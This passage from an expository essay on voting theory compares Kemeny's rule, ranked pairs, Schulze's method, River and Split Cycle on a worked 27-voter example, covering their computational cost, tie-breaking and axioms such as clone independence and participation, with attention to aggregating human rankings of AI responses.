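This fixes the order abc and leaves only four places for d, which rules out 20 of the 24 rankings before the search starts. Phung and Hamel (2025) developed a more general version of this test in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*. Their version compares moving one alternative down with moving the other up, and they repeat it as each settled pair makes others easier to settle.

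They tested their method on a MacBook Air, using random elections drawn from Mallows's model with 100 alternatives and 5 to 20 voters. They ran 100 elections for each of 24 combinations of voter number and accuracy, meaning how often a voter orders a pair of alternatives correctly. The method solved all but four of the 2,400 elections within the limit of 300 seconds. Those four had five voters with an accuracy of only 50.5%, so the ballots were almost random. When accuracy was 53 or 54%, the method was on average 200 to 1,000 times faster than a commercial solver that only split the alternatives into groups.

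Mallows's model assumes a single true ranking, so these elections may be easier than ones in which voters' interests conflict. But Phung and Hamel tested real rankings, using every dataset of complete, strict rankings in the public library PrefLib, and only four datasets exceeded the limit. Each of the four had a group of more than 200 alternatives that the majorities did not split.

The method has limits at larger sizes. For 500 alternatives, Phung and Hamel timed only the preparation. With ten voters who were right 51% of the time, the preparation settled about 95% of the pairs in two seconds, but the largest set of alternatives that still had to be ranked together contained, on average, 496 of the 500.

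### Near-optimal rankings and different winners

For larger elections, a developer can accept a ranking that is close to optimal. Researchers have proved many guarantees that a method's ranking will have at most a fixed multiple of the minimum number of disagreements. *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (2025) lists two. A method close to the Borda count gives at most 5 times the minimum. Dwork and colleagues' method, which minimizes how many places each alternative moves instead of how many pairs change order, gives at most 2 times the minimum.

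Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman found a simple method with a better guarantee, first published in 2005. It picks an alternative at random, puts everything that beats it above it and everything else below, then orders each group the same way. If we take the better of this ranking and a randomly chosen ballot, the expected number of disagreements is at most 11/7 of the minimum. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum, but its running time is far too long for practical use.

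Such guarantees can be uninformative when a group is badly divided. The worst ranking for the 27 voters is dcba, the reverse of abcd, with 162 − 66 = 96 disagreements. That is less than 11/7 of 66, which is about 104, so every ranking meets the guarantee.

The random method itself does much better than its guarantee here, but not at choosing the winner. We can work out what it returns for each first pick:

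| First pick | Ranking | Disagreements | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | dabc | 67 | d |
| b | abcd | 66 | a |
| c | abcd | 66 | a |
| d | bcda | 73 | b |

It averages 68 disagreements, only 3% above the minimum, yet half the time its top policy is not Kemeny's winner. An algorithm has to come within about 1.5% of the minimum to guarantee that it separates abcd from dabc.

An approximation may even fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Of the standard methods that Phung and Hamel (2026) compare in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, only Copeland's, which guarantees a factor of 4, always does so. They also tested new approximations on random elections with 50 alternatives. The most successful variant found an optimal ranking in all 100 elections with 20 voters, but the best result with five voters was 35 of 100. It is therefore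 risky to assume that an approximate ranking is optimal when there are few voters and many alternatives.

How much this matters depends on why the group chose Kemeny's rule. If the aim is to estimate a true ranking, stopping at dabc does little harm, because the ballots favor abcd over it only slightly. But if the voters have conflicting interests and agreed to be bound by the rule's output, dabc is the wrong output. Supporters of a would have lost because of a random pick or a time limit, and a developer who preferred d could keep rerunning the program until d won. If exact computation is out of reach, the group should at least commit to an algorithm, a random seed and a time limit before anyone votes. It would then be using a different rule, whose properties would have to be proved separately.

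Most plausible uses in AI training don't come near this limit. If a jury ranks four responses to each of a million prompts, a computer can quickly check all 24 possible rankings for each prompt, or 24 million in total. A single ranking of thousands of responses could exceed the limit, but people could not fill in such ballots anyway. Researchers who compare large numbers of AI agents have used learned approximations instead. Groups that want an exact and easily checked result for many options have good reason to consider ranked pairs or Schulze's method, both of which run in polynomial time when no margins are tied.

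## Ranked pairs and Schulze's method: following the strongest majorities

Ranked pairs gives the 27 voters the ranking dabc, so d, the policy that Kemeny's rule puts last, comes first. Schulze's method gives bdac, so b wins. Both rules use the same six margins as Kemeny's rule, but they never add them and only compare two at a time to see which is larger. This makes them much faster to compute and means that no collection of small majorities can outweigh a large one.

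### Ranked pairs: largest majorities first

Tideman's 1987 description, which *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) quotes, begins with the two largest majorities and requires the final ranking to respect both. This is always possible, because it takes at least three majorities to form a cycle. The rule then tries to keep the third largest, the fourth, and so on:

1. List the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
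2. Go down the list and lock each majority in, unless it would close a cycle with majorities already locked. In that case, skip it.
3. Read the ranking off the locked majorities.

The last step always works when no margins are equal. If the rule skips a majority, a chain of locked majorities already orders that pair the other way. So every pair has an order, and the locked majorities contain no cycle.

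| Majority | Margin | Decision | Reason for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over c | 13 | lock | |
| a over c | 11 | lock | |
| d over a | 9 | lock | |
| c over d | 7 | skip | d over a and a over c already put d above c |
| a over b | 5 | lock | |
| b over d | 3 | skip | d over a and a over b already put d above b |

The locked majorities give the ranking d, a, b, c, which differs from Kemeny's only in the position of d. Ranked pairs locks d over a before it reaches either of the smaller majorities against d, so it never compares their sum with the majority for d over a, whereas Kemeny's rule does.

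A simple program for ranked pairs searches for a chain in the opposite direction each time it considers a majority. With 100 alternatives there are 4,950 majorities, and each search looks at no more than about 10,000 pairs, so the program takes at most about 50 million steps. It has to consider the majorities in order, though, because each decision depends on the earlier ones. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) proves that finding the ranked pairs winner is P-complete, even with a fixed order for equal margins. P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, but most researchers believe that some of them cannot be sped up dramatically by dividing the work among many processors.

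### Schulze's method: chains of majorities

Schulze's method compares two alternatives by the chains of majorities that connect them. A path from x to y is a chain in which a majority prefers x to some alternative, another majority prefers that alternative to the next, and so on down to y. The strength of a path is the smallest margin along it. S(x, y) is the strength of the strongest path from x to y, or 0 if there is no path. The method ranks x above y if S(x, y) is larger than S(y, x).

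More voters prefer a to b than b to a, by a margin of 5. This direct majority is the strongest path from a to b, so S(a, b) = 5. Two paths lead from b to a. The one through c and then d has margins of 13, 7 and 9, so its strength is 7. The one through d alone has a strength of 3. Therefore S(b, a) = 7, and Schulze's method ranks b above a.

We don't have to list every path to find these strengths. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, uses a standard algorithm, published by Robert Floyd and Stephen Warshall in 1962. It starts with the direct majorities and allows one more alternative at a time as a stopover. For each new stopover k, it updates every pair x and y:

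S(x, y) = the larger of S(x, y) and min[ S(x, k), S(k, y) ]

In the 27-voter election, the four rounds make these changes:

- With a as a stopover, d reaches b with strength 5 and c with strength 9.
- With b as a stopover, a reaches d with strength 3.
- With c as a stopover, a reaches d with strength 7, and b reaches d with strength 7 instead of 3.
- With d as a stopover, b reaches a with strength 7, and c reaches a with strength 7 and b with strength 5.

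| Strongest path from | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| b | 7 | – | 13 | 7 |
| c | 7 | 5 | – | 7 |
| d | 9 | 5 | 9 | – |

Policy b ranks above both a and d by 7 to 5, and above c by 13 to 5. Policy d ranks above both a and c by 9 to 7, and a ranks above c by 11 to 7. The ranking is b, d, a, c.

These comparisons can't form a cycle, because paths can be joined end to end. Suppose x ranks above y and y above z, but S(z, x) is at least as large as S(x, z). Let s be the smaller of S(x, y) and S(y, z). Joining the two paths shows that S(x, z) is at least s, so S(z, x) is too. If s is S(x, y), there is a path from y through z to x with strength at least S(x, y), which contradicts x ranking above y. If s is S(y, z), there is a path from z through x to y with strength at least S(y, z), which contradicts y ranking above z.

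When no margins are equal, Schulze's method always has a single winner, but it can leave a tie lower in the ranking. Two alternatives tie when the strongest paths between them in each direction have the same weakest majority. This can happen with only four alternatives. A group that needs a complete ranking may therefore also need a tie-breaking rule.

The algorithm makes m(m − 1)(m − 2) updates for m alternatives, which is 24 for our four policies and 970,200 for 100 alternatives. Schulze warns that the loop over stopovers must be the outermost of the three, or one pass may miss the strongest paths.

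If the group needs only the winner, most of this work is unnecessary. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, 2024) describes an algorithm that picks an alternative at random, finds the strongest paths to and from it, and keeps only the alternatives that rank above it. It repeats this until nothing ranks above its pick. In our election, b and d would remain if the first pick were a, and only b would remain if the next were d. With 1,000 alternatives, the full algorithm makes nearly a billion updates, while this one needs at most about eight rounds on average, each with two searches of roughly a million steps.

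At that size, counting the votes may take longer than finding the winner. Each ballot that ranks 1,000 alternatives contains 499,500 pairwise comparisons. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2021) gives evidence that most of this work is unavoidable. If there are about as many voters as alternatives, an algorithm that built the margin graph in clearly fewer than m^2.5 steps would also lead to a breakthrough on other well-studied problems.

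### Three ways to overturn a majority

The three rules disagree about what makes it costly to overturn majorities.

| Rule | Ranking | Majorities overturned (margin) | Total margin | Largest majority against the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | abcd | d over a (9) | 9 | 9 |
| Ranked pairs | dabc | c over d (7), b over d (3) | 10 | 7 |
| Schulze | bdac | c over d (7), a over b (5) | 12 | 5 |

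Kemeny's rule minimizes the total margin of the overturned majorities. Ranked pairs makes the largest overturned majority as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Every ranking must overturn a majority of at least 7, because that is the smallest margin in the cycle of a, c and d. The largest overturned majority is 7 for both dabc and bdac, but the second largest is 3 for dabc and 5 for bdac, so dabc is better by this standard.

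Schulze's winner, b, would also win under the minimax rule, which elects the alternative whose worst defeat is the smallest. Schulze cites random simulations from 2009 in which the two methods agreed in almost 99% of elections. They can differ because minimax depends only on each alternative's defeats, while Schulze's method also depends on the paths from each alternative to the others. Suppose three alternatives form a cycle with large margins and each beats a fourth by one vote. Minimax elects the fourth, but Schulze's method puts it last because no path leads from it to any other alternative.

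Schulze's ranking of our four policies awkwardly relies on a majority that it also overturns. Policy b ranks above a and d only because of paths that use the majority for c over d, but the final ranking puts d above c. Ranked pairs cannot do this, since every locked majority holds in its final ranking. This counts in favor of ranked pairs if the group wants one consistent set of reasons for the whole ranking. It matters less if the group needs only a winner, because b's supporters can then use the majority for c over d to reply to objections without proposing that c should rank above d.

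### Answering a majority's complaint

Whichever policy wins, some majority prefers another one. Supporters of c can complain about d's victory, for example, because 17 of the 27 voters prefer c to d. But larger majorities prefer d to a and a to c. Anyone who thinks a margin of 7 should be decisive would also have to accept margins of 9 and 11, which together put d above c.

*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) defines an alternative x as immune if, for every alternative y that beats x, there is a path from x to y at least as strong as y's margin over x.

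| Winner | Majority against it (votes, margin) | Strongest reply (margins) |
|---|---|---|
| d, ranked pairs | c over d (17–10, 7) | d over a (9), a over c (11) |
| d, ranked pairs | b over d (15–12, 3) | d over a (9), a over b (5) |
| b, Schulze | a over b (16–11, 5) | b over c (13), c over d (7), d over a (9) |
| a, Kemeny | d over a (18–9, 9) | a over c (11), c over d (7): too weak |

So b and d are immune, but Kemeny's winner, a, is not. Neither is c, because b beats it 20–7 and no chain of majorities leads from c back to b with every margin at least 13.

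Split Cycle is the voting method that elects every immune alternative. Holliday and Pacuit describe an equivalent procedure, which marks the majority with the smallest margin in each cycle and then discards all the marked majorities together. Any alternative with no remaining majority against it wins. In our election, this discards b over d, c over d and a over b, leaving b and d undefeated.

These are the same three majorities that Condorcet's instruction removes when we follow it until no cycle is left. Split Cycle and Condorcet's instruction differ when a small majority belongs to no cycle. Holliday and Pacuit give an example in which a, b and c form a cycle whose smallest margin is 3, and all three beat d, though a does so by only 1. Condorcet's instruction would discard a's majority over d before breaking the cycle. Split Cycle keeps that majority, because the conflict among a, b and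 c gives no reason to doubt that d should lose.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that the winners under ranked pairs and Schulze's method are always immune. For Schulze's method, this follows from the definition. If a majority prefers y to the winner x, that majority is itself a path from y to x, and x's strongest path to y is at least as strong as any path from y to x. Under ranked pairs, if a majority prefers y to the winner x, the rule must have skipped that majority, or x would not have come first. The rule skips it only when locked majorities already lead from x to y. Those majorities all come earlier in the list, so none has a smaller margin.

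Ranked pairs and Schulze's method can therefore elect different winners only when at least two alternatives are immune. Kemeny's rule can elect an alternative that is not immune, as it does here.

This does not settle the case against a. Immunity compares majorities one at a time, so anyone who relies on it assumes that small majorities should not add up against a large one. A defender of Kemeny's rule rejects that assumption. If ballots are independent evidence about a true ranking, there is good reason to add the majorities up. If the voters have conflicting interests, I think immunity is the better test, because supporters of d will want a reason they can check against their own complaint.

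The replies also have a weakness, because the majorities in a path consist of different people and few voters may agree with the whole path. In the reply to c's supporters, 18 voters prefer d to a and 19 prefer a to c, but only the 10 who already prefer d to c hold both preferences. The reply shows that the group's majorities are inconsistent, but the 17 voters who prefer c to d may each have consistent views.

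Holliday and Pacuit raise a related objection to both ranked pairs and Schulze's method. They argue that one alternative should exclude another from the winning set only if a majority prefers the first to the second. Otherwise it is hard to explain to the loser's supporters why comparisons with other alternatives should decide the matter. Ranked pairs violates this condition here because it rejects b, which is immune, in favor of d, although 15 of the 27 voters prefer b to d. Split Cycle satisfies the condition but leaves both b and d as winners, so the group then needs a lottery or a runoff. In a runoff with the same voters, b would win by 15 to 12.

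### Proofs that a group can check

A developer who announces a winner can also publish the replies. For ranked pairs, the locked majorities contain all of them. If d wins, anyone can look up a path from d to the policy they prefer and check its margins against the ballots.

The strength table doesn't include the paths behind Schulze's result, but the algorithm can record them as it runs. A system using Schulze's method can also publish a short proof that one alternative, x, ranks above another, y. The proof consists of a path from x to y with strength s and a division of the alternatives into two groups, one containing x and the other containing y. The groups must be chosen so that every majority for a member of y's group over a member of x's group has a margin below s. Any path from y to x has to cross from y's group to x's group, so it must be weaker than s.

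For b, the same division works against all three rivals, with b in one group and a, c and d in the other. The only majority that crosses toward b is a over b, with a margin of 5, while b reaches each of the others with a strength of at least 7. To compare d with a, we can put b and d in one group and a and c in the other. The majorities that cross toward d's group have margins of 7 and 5, both below the direct margin of 9 for d over a.

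Checking such a proof takes at most about m² steps, and every comparison that Schulze's method makes has one. The same guarantee is impossible for Kemeny's rule unless NP equals coNP. For a group that has to trust a developer's count, this seems to me a stronger reason than speed to prefer the two path-based rules.

### River: keeping only one defeat for each loser

With many alternatives, the locked majorities of ranked pairs can form a dense tangle, and finding a reply in it may take a computer. Döring, Brill and Heitzig propose a simpler variant called River, which Heitzig first described on a mailing list in 2004. River goes through the majorities in the same order as ranked pairs and also skips any that would close a cycle. It has one extra rule: it skips a majority against an alternative that already has a locked majority against it. In the 27-voter election, it makes these decisions:

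- b over c (13): lock.
- a over c (11): skip, because c already has b against it.
- d over a (9): lock.
- c over d (7): lock, because nothing yet leads from d to c.
- a over b (5): skip, because b over c, c over d and d over a would form a cycle with it.
- b over d (3): skip, because d already has c against it.

The result runs from b to c to d to a, and b wins. In general, River produces a tree with the winner at the root and exactly one path from the winner to every other alternative. With 14 alternatives, the tree has 13 majorities, while ranked pairs can lock as many as 91. River's winner is always immune, for the same reason as under ranked pairs. If River skipped a majority against the winner, the extra rule can't be the reason, since the winner has no locked majority against it. The skipped majority must therefore have been one that would have closed a cycle, and the rest of that cycle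 is the reply.

River is a variant of ranked pairs, but here it agrees with Schulze's method instead. Once b over c is locked, River discards the majority for a over c as redundant, because c has already lost. Ranked pairs keeps that majority, which completes a chain of majorities from d to c and so blocks c over d. Without that chain, River locks c over d, which later keeps out a over b. It is hard to see why the 19–8 majority for a over c should stop counting just because c has also lost to b. The argument for River is that its results are easy to check and that it resists certain changes in the menu of alternatives.

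River is a method for choosing a winner, so a system that needs the whole ranking has to get it from another rule. The tree should not be read as a group ranking, even though here it is a single line, b, c, d, a. The ranking bcda would overturn the majority for a over c, the second largest in the election.

### When margins are equal

All these results depend on the six margins being different. Suppose one of the five voters with the ballot bdac moves a above d, making it badc. The margin of d over a then falls from 9 to 7, equal to the margin of c over d, and the other margins stay the same.

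Ranked pairs still locks b over c and a over c first. If it considers d over a next, it returns dabc, as before. If it considers c over d next, it locks that majority, skips d over a because it would close a cycle, locks the remaining two majorities, and returns abcd. So d comes first or last depending on which of two equal majorities the program considers first.

Döring, Brill and Heitzig describe a common way to fix the order, which is to sort equal majorities alphabetically by the preferred alternative and then by the other one. Since c comes before d, this would lock c over d and elect a. In reverse alphabetical order, d would win. A fixed order is fast, but it makes the result depend on the names of the policies, so it breaks neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat all alternatives alike. A developer who merged jury rankings this way would introduce a bias toward whichever response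 the software listed first.

A group could instead take the tie-breaking order from one voter's ballot. This treats the alternatives alike but gives that voter extra influence. Drawing the voter at random gives everyone the same chance of that influence, but repeating the count may change the result. Arora and colleagues note that Schulze proposes using a random ballot to break ties in his method. The tie-breaking rule can affect other properties too. Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that ranked pairs is fully independent of clones, such as two paraphrases of one answer, only with suitable tie-breaking.

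Another approach, called parallel-universes tiebreaking, is to try every possible order and count an alternative as a winner if it wins under at least one. This treats all voters and all alternatives alike, but it can return several winners. In the altered election it returns a and d.

Trying every order is easy for a jury of five that ranks four responses, since there are at most 6! = 720 orders and sometimes only eight. With ten responses there are 45 margins, which can still take only three values, so there are at least (15!)^3 orders, which is more than 10^36. Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that, for ranked pairs, deciding whether a given alternative wins under some order is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. There is therefore probably no fast method for deciding this.

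One suitable tie-breaking order is enough to prove that an alternative can win, but proving that it cannot may be very hard. *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) argues that ruling out other winners matters even when only one alternative can win, since the public should know that the result didn't depend on how officials broke ties. In *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2019), Wang, Sikdar and colleagues developed search methods that prune orders that cannot produce a new winner and try promising ones first. These methods were faster overall than integer programming in their tests on synthetic and real elections, but the worst case remains hard.

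River avoids the problem. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds River's winners under all orders in polynomial time. The algorithm goes through the majorities once, from largest to smallest, and works out which ones River could lock under some order. River's extra rule makes this manageable because once an alternative has a locked majority against it under every order, it cannot win, and the algorithm can ignore all smaller majorities against it.

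The algorithm also produces a proof for each winner. It starts a tree at that alternative and repeatedly adds the largest available majority that leads from the tree to an alternative outside it. River then elects that alternative under a tie-breaking order that puts the tree's majorities ahead of others with the same margin. Malanowski (2024), in *Conquering the Multiverse*, had already reached polynomial time by running River once for each alternative, with a tie-breaking order designed to help that alternative win. The thesis also cut the time for a single run of River from about m⁴ steps to about m² log m.

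Schulze's method compares strengths directly and reports a tie when they are equal, so it doesn't need to put equal majorities in order. In the altered election, b still wins alone, by 7 to 5 against both a and d. The tie affects only the lower places, where a ranks above c and d ties with both. River also elects b, whichever of the two equal majorities comes first.

Both methods can produce a tie for first place. With the symmetrical ballots abc, bca and cab, Schulze's method returns all three alternatives, and so does River when we try every order.

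## What each rule guarantees and what it gives up

Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method elect a, d and b respectively from the same 27 ballots, and nothing in those ballots shows which rule is best. Voting theorists compare rules by asking how the result changes when the election changes, for example when two groups merge, the menu gains an option or a voter stays home. Each requirement is an axiom, a condition that a rule must meet in every possible election, so one counterexample shows that a rule fails. A committee that votes once a year may never encounter a counterexample, but an AI system that applies the rule to thousands of groups and menus probably will, and usually no one will be checking its results.

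### Merging groups that agree

Suppose that a developer asks juries in two countries to rank the same policies, and both juries arrive at the same ranking. Reinforcement, also called consistency, requires the rule to return that ranking for the merged jury too. Kemeny's rule does, because its disagreement counts add up across groups. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that no other ranking rule does so if it also meets two conditions:

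- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- A Condorcet condition for rankings: if a majority prefers x to y, the group ranking never has y immediately above x. If x and y tie, the rule allows them as neighbors in either order.

The proof shows why the rule must add margins. Reinforcement and the two conditions imply that the rule can use only the margins. They also imply that if two margin graphs both lead to ranking r, so does any mixture of them, so the graphs leading to r form a convex region. Flat boundaries separate these regions. Young and Levenglick show that the boundary between two neighboring rankings must give equal weight to every pair the rankings order differently. A rule with these boundaries compares rankings by adding margins, as Kemeny's rule does.

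This argument doesn't depend on there being a true ranking, so it also applies to voters whose interests conflict. Supporters of d asked why two smaller majorities should count together against the 18 voters who prefer d to a. One answer is that any other rule meeting the two conditions would sometimes undo a ranking that two groups had agreed on.

Ranked pairs can rank two halves of an electorate identically and still rank the whole very differently. In Conitzer and Sandholm's election, it ranks each half abcd but the whole bcda. Schulze's method fails too. It ranks the 27 voters' policies bdac. Three more voters, with the ballots bdac, badc and dcab, have no majority cycle and also produce bdac. In the merged election of 30 voters, the majorities for a over b, b over d and c over d all have a margin of 4. The strongest paths between b and d have a strength of 4 in both directions, so b,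 which won both separate elections outright, only ties with d.

The guarantee covers only groups that agree on the entire ranking. That can easily happen with three or four alternatives, but it will be rare with ten. People are more likely to notice when two groups elect the same winner and the merged group elects another. Young and Levenglick prove that no completion rule can prevent this. Here is a case that catches all of them that drop the weakest majority in a three-way cycle:

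| Group | Ballots | a against b | b against c | c against a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 voters | 6 abc, 5 bca, 4 cab | 10–5 | 11–4 | 9–6 |
| 9 voters | 5 acb, 4 cab | 9–0 | 0–9 | 4–5 |
| All 24 | | 19–5 | 11–13 | 13–11 |

In the first group, the majorities form a cycle whose weakest link is the majority for c over a, and all three rules elect a. In the second group, a is the Condorcet winner. But c beats both rivals in the merged group, so every completion rule must elect c there, although each group elects a on its own. A rule that elected b or c from the first group would face a similar problem with a different second group.

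Among rules that treat all voters and all alternatives alike, only scoring rules such as the Borda count guarantee that if two groups separately choose the same winner, their combined votes will too. But scoring rules can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. A developer who had already announced a as the winner in both countries would have to explain why the combined result was different, but 13 of the 24 voters prefer c to a.

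### Near-copies on the menu

Clones are alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a member of the clone set wins or whether any particular alternative outside the set wins.

Kemeny's rule fails this test in the 15-voter election above. The majorities are a over b by 5, b over c by 7 and c over a by 3, so the rule overturns the last and returns the ranking abc. The failure appears when we add c′, a slightly worse paraphrase of c that every voter ranks directly below c.

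| Ranking | Majorities overturned | Cost before | Cost with c′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, c′ | c over a, c′ over a | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| b, c, c′, a | a over b | 5 | 5 |
| c, c′, a, b | b over c, b over c′ | 7 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

The winner changes from a to b, and a drops from first place to last, although no voter has changed their mind about a, b or c. If a developer fits a reward function to this ranking, it will score a lowest of the four responses. Copies can also hurt the option they copy. Two extra copies of a would raise the penalty for putting a first to 9, and c would win with a penalty of 7.

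Ranked pairs and Schulze's method still elect a when c′ joins. Ranked pairs locks in b over c, b over c′ and a over b, then skips both majorities against a. Under Schulze's method, the strongest path from a to b has a strength of 5, while the strongest path from b to a has a strength of only 3. The second majority of 3 against a doesn't change either result because neither rule adds margins together.

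The failure is also a problem for the statistical case for Kemeny's rule, which depends on the assumption that a voter judges each pair independently. A voter who thinks c is better than a will almost certainly think the same of a paraphrase of c, so the rule counts one judgment twice. Anyone using Kemeny's rule to find a true ranking therefore has an additional reason to remove near-copies first.

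Near-copies are common when software generates the options. A language model that samples eight answers to one prompt will often return several that differ only in wording. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) give two more cases in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*. A group voting on drafts of its guiding principles can easily end up with two nearly identical drafts, and a company can enter a second, slightly retrained version of its model on a leaderboard.

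They also describe a repair in which an algorithm finds the clone sets in the ballots, treats each set as a single alternative, runs any neutral rule on the shorter list and then runs it again inside the winning set. If the original rule runs in polynomial time, so does the repaired one. The repair depends on exact clones. If a single voter ranks b between c and c′, then c and c′ no longer count as clones, and the repaired Kemeny rule may again count both.

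The repaired rules meet a stronger axiom, composition consistency, that also governs which clone wins. It requires the rule to give the same result as a vote between clone sets followed by a vote inside the winning set. Suppose all 15 voters rank two versions of a, a and a′, next to each other, and 8 of them prefer a to a′. A vote between the two versions would elect a, but Schulze's method ties them. The direct majority for a over a′ has a margin of only 1, while paths through b and c link each version to the other with a strength of 3. Ranked pairs skips c's majorities against both versions, locks in a over a′ and elects a.

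Berker and colleagues find that most well-known clone-independent rules fail composition consistency, and they identify a variant of ranked pairs that satisfies it. Schulze does list composition consistency for his method, but in a part of his work that adds a tie-breaking procedure. Tie-breaking matters more here because any alternative outside a set of clones has the same margin against each clone in it, so elections with clones nearly always contain equal margins. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that produces a full ranking and treats all voters alike can be composition-consistent.

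People also have to believe a rule's guarantee against clones. If those who prefer c fear that c′ will split their support, they may withdraw c′ even though the rule makes this unnecessary. Instant runoff is independent of clones, yet major American parties still hold primaries before the few elections that use it. Berker and colleagues suggest that this kind of doubt may be one reason.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) defines a test of how easy it is to see that a rule is independent of clones. The test uses an imagined observer who can read a complete record of the count but can do only a small, fixed amount of computation. Ranked pairs passes because the count can proceed in rounds that let this observer see that a clone makes no difference. The paper proves that Schulze's method cannot be presented in any such way. The two rules protect equally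 well against clones, and differ only in how that protection can be explained to voters.

### Options that nobody prefers

An alternative is Pareto-dominated if some other alternative is higher on every ballot. Independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives requires that adding such an alternative never changes the winner. This seems reasonable, since every voter prefers another available option. Kemeny's rule fails this requirement in the clone example, where adding c′ changes the winner even though all 15 voters prefer c to c′.

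Clone independence does not protect ranked pairs here, because a dominated option need not sit next to the one that dominates it. Consider 13 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | dbac |
| 4 | bacd |
| 2 | cbda |
| 2 | cdba |

Under ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule, adding an option that everyone ranks below another can change the winner. In one example, everyone prefers b to a. Without a, the majorities are b over c (margin 5), c over d (3) and d over b (1), so ranked pairs drops the last and elects b. When a is included, d beats a by 5 and a beats c by 5. Ranked pairs locks in both of these first, so it skips c over d, which would close a cycle. It then locks in d over b, and d wins. Kemeny's rule also switches from b to d.

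Option b loses to d because of a, an option that all 13 voters rank below b. By Holliday and Pacuit's definition, a is a spoiler because b would win without it, more voters prefer b to a than a to b, and neither wins when a is included. They prove that this cannot happen under Split Cycle, which here keeps b as a winner alongside d.

Schulze's method elects b from these ballots with or without a, but it fails in another election, where removing a changes the winner from d to c. That election has 19 voters and five alternatives: 4 cedba, 4 ebacd, 3 cdeba, 3 dbace, 2 ebadc, 2 bdace and 1 badce. Again everyone prefers b to a. Without a, d beats only b, by a single vote, so every path from d has a strength of 1 and c wins. With a included, d beats a by 5, and paths through a connect d to every other rival with a strength of 5. No rival has a path to d stronger than 3, so d wins.

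Döring and colleagues prove that River satisfies the axiom, given suitable tie-breaking, and that Split Cycle, ranked pairs and Schulze's method do not. If everyone prefers b to a, River locks in that unanimous majority at the start. Any voter who prefers a to some z also prefers b to z, so b's margin over z is at least as large as a's, and River processes it first. By the time River reaches a over z, either z already has a locked majority against it or the new majority would close a cycle. River therefore never locks in a over z, so a has nothing below it in River's tree.

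A group that prefers ranked pairs could delete dominated options before counting, since they are easy to find: the margin against them equals the number of voters. But one dissenting ballot among a thousand is enough to keep a bad option on the list. River's protection does not require unanimity. Döring and colleagues extend it to cases in which b does at least as well as a against every other alternative and b's margin over a is at least as large as any other margin involving a. This is a substantial advantage when a model writes the list, because a model can easily produce a worse version of any answer.

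### When voters do better by staying home

Participation requires that no voter ever gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. Kemeny's rule violates it in the 27-voter election. Policy a wins, although six voters have the ballot bcda and so rank it last. If two of the six had stayed away, the majority margin for d over a would have fallen from 9 to 7, and the combined margins for b over d and c over d would have fallen from 10 to 6. Kemeny's rule would then have overturned b over d and c over d instead of d over a. The group ranking would have been dabc, with the two voters' third choice first instead of their last.

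Ranked pairs can also penalize people for voting. With 15 voters and the ballots 4 abcd, 4 dcab, 3 bcda, 2 bdca, 1 acbd and 1 cabd, it elects c. If two of the abcd voters abstain, it elects b, which they prefer to c.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four alternatives and 25 voters, every completion rule that always names a single winner is subject to the no-show paradox, in which a voter can get a better result by not voting. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) found the exact threshold using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. With four alternatives, some such rule avoids the paradox for up to 11 voters, but none does for 12 or more.

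The solver also helped them find a proof that people can read. The following version starts with ten voters: 2 abdc, 2 dcab, 3 bdca and 3 cabd. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves this set of ballots unchanged, so it is enough to consider a rule that elects a or b. Suppose the rule satisfies participation.

1. Two voters with the ballot abcd join. They must not end up worse off, so the winner is still a or b.
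2. Suppose it is a. Two bdca voters leave. They rank a last, and leaving must not help them, so a still wins. One acdb voter joins, and a must win again. But c now beats every rival by 6 to 5, so a completion rule has to elect c.
3. The winner after the first step must therefore be b. One dcab voter, who ranks b last, leaves, and b still wins. Two cabd voters leave, and the winner is b or d.
4. If it is b, let two bacd voters join. Then b must still win, but a beats every rival.
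5. If it is d, let one abcd voter leave and three dcba voters join. Then d must still win, but b beats every rival.

Every path ends in a contradiction, and no step involves more than 12 voters. Adding more alternatives does not avoid the contradiction, because all the voters could rank the extra ones at the bottom.

For 11 voters or fewer, the solver produced a completion rule that satisfies participation. The rule is a lookup table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 margin graphs. The table picks one of Kemeny's winners in 98% of them, but Kemeny's rule can violate participation with as few as four voters. The ballots cbad, badc, adcb and dcba produce a four-way tie under Kemeny's rule. No matter how the group breaks the tie, the voter who ranks the winner last would have got their third choice by not voting. A developer with small juries could use the table, but would find it hard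 to justify its choices to the jurors except by citing the axioms it satisfies.

The conflict does not arise with three alternatives. Moulin showed that in this case the minimax rule, with a fixed order for breaking ties, satisfies participation. Kemeny, Schulze and Ranked Pairs all elect the minimax winner when there are three alternatives and no margins are equal.

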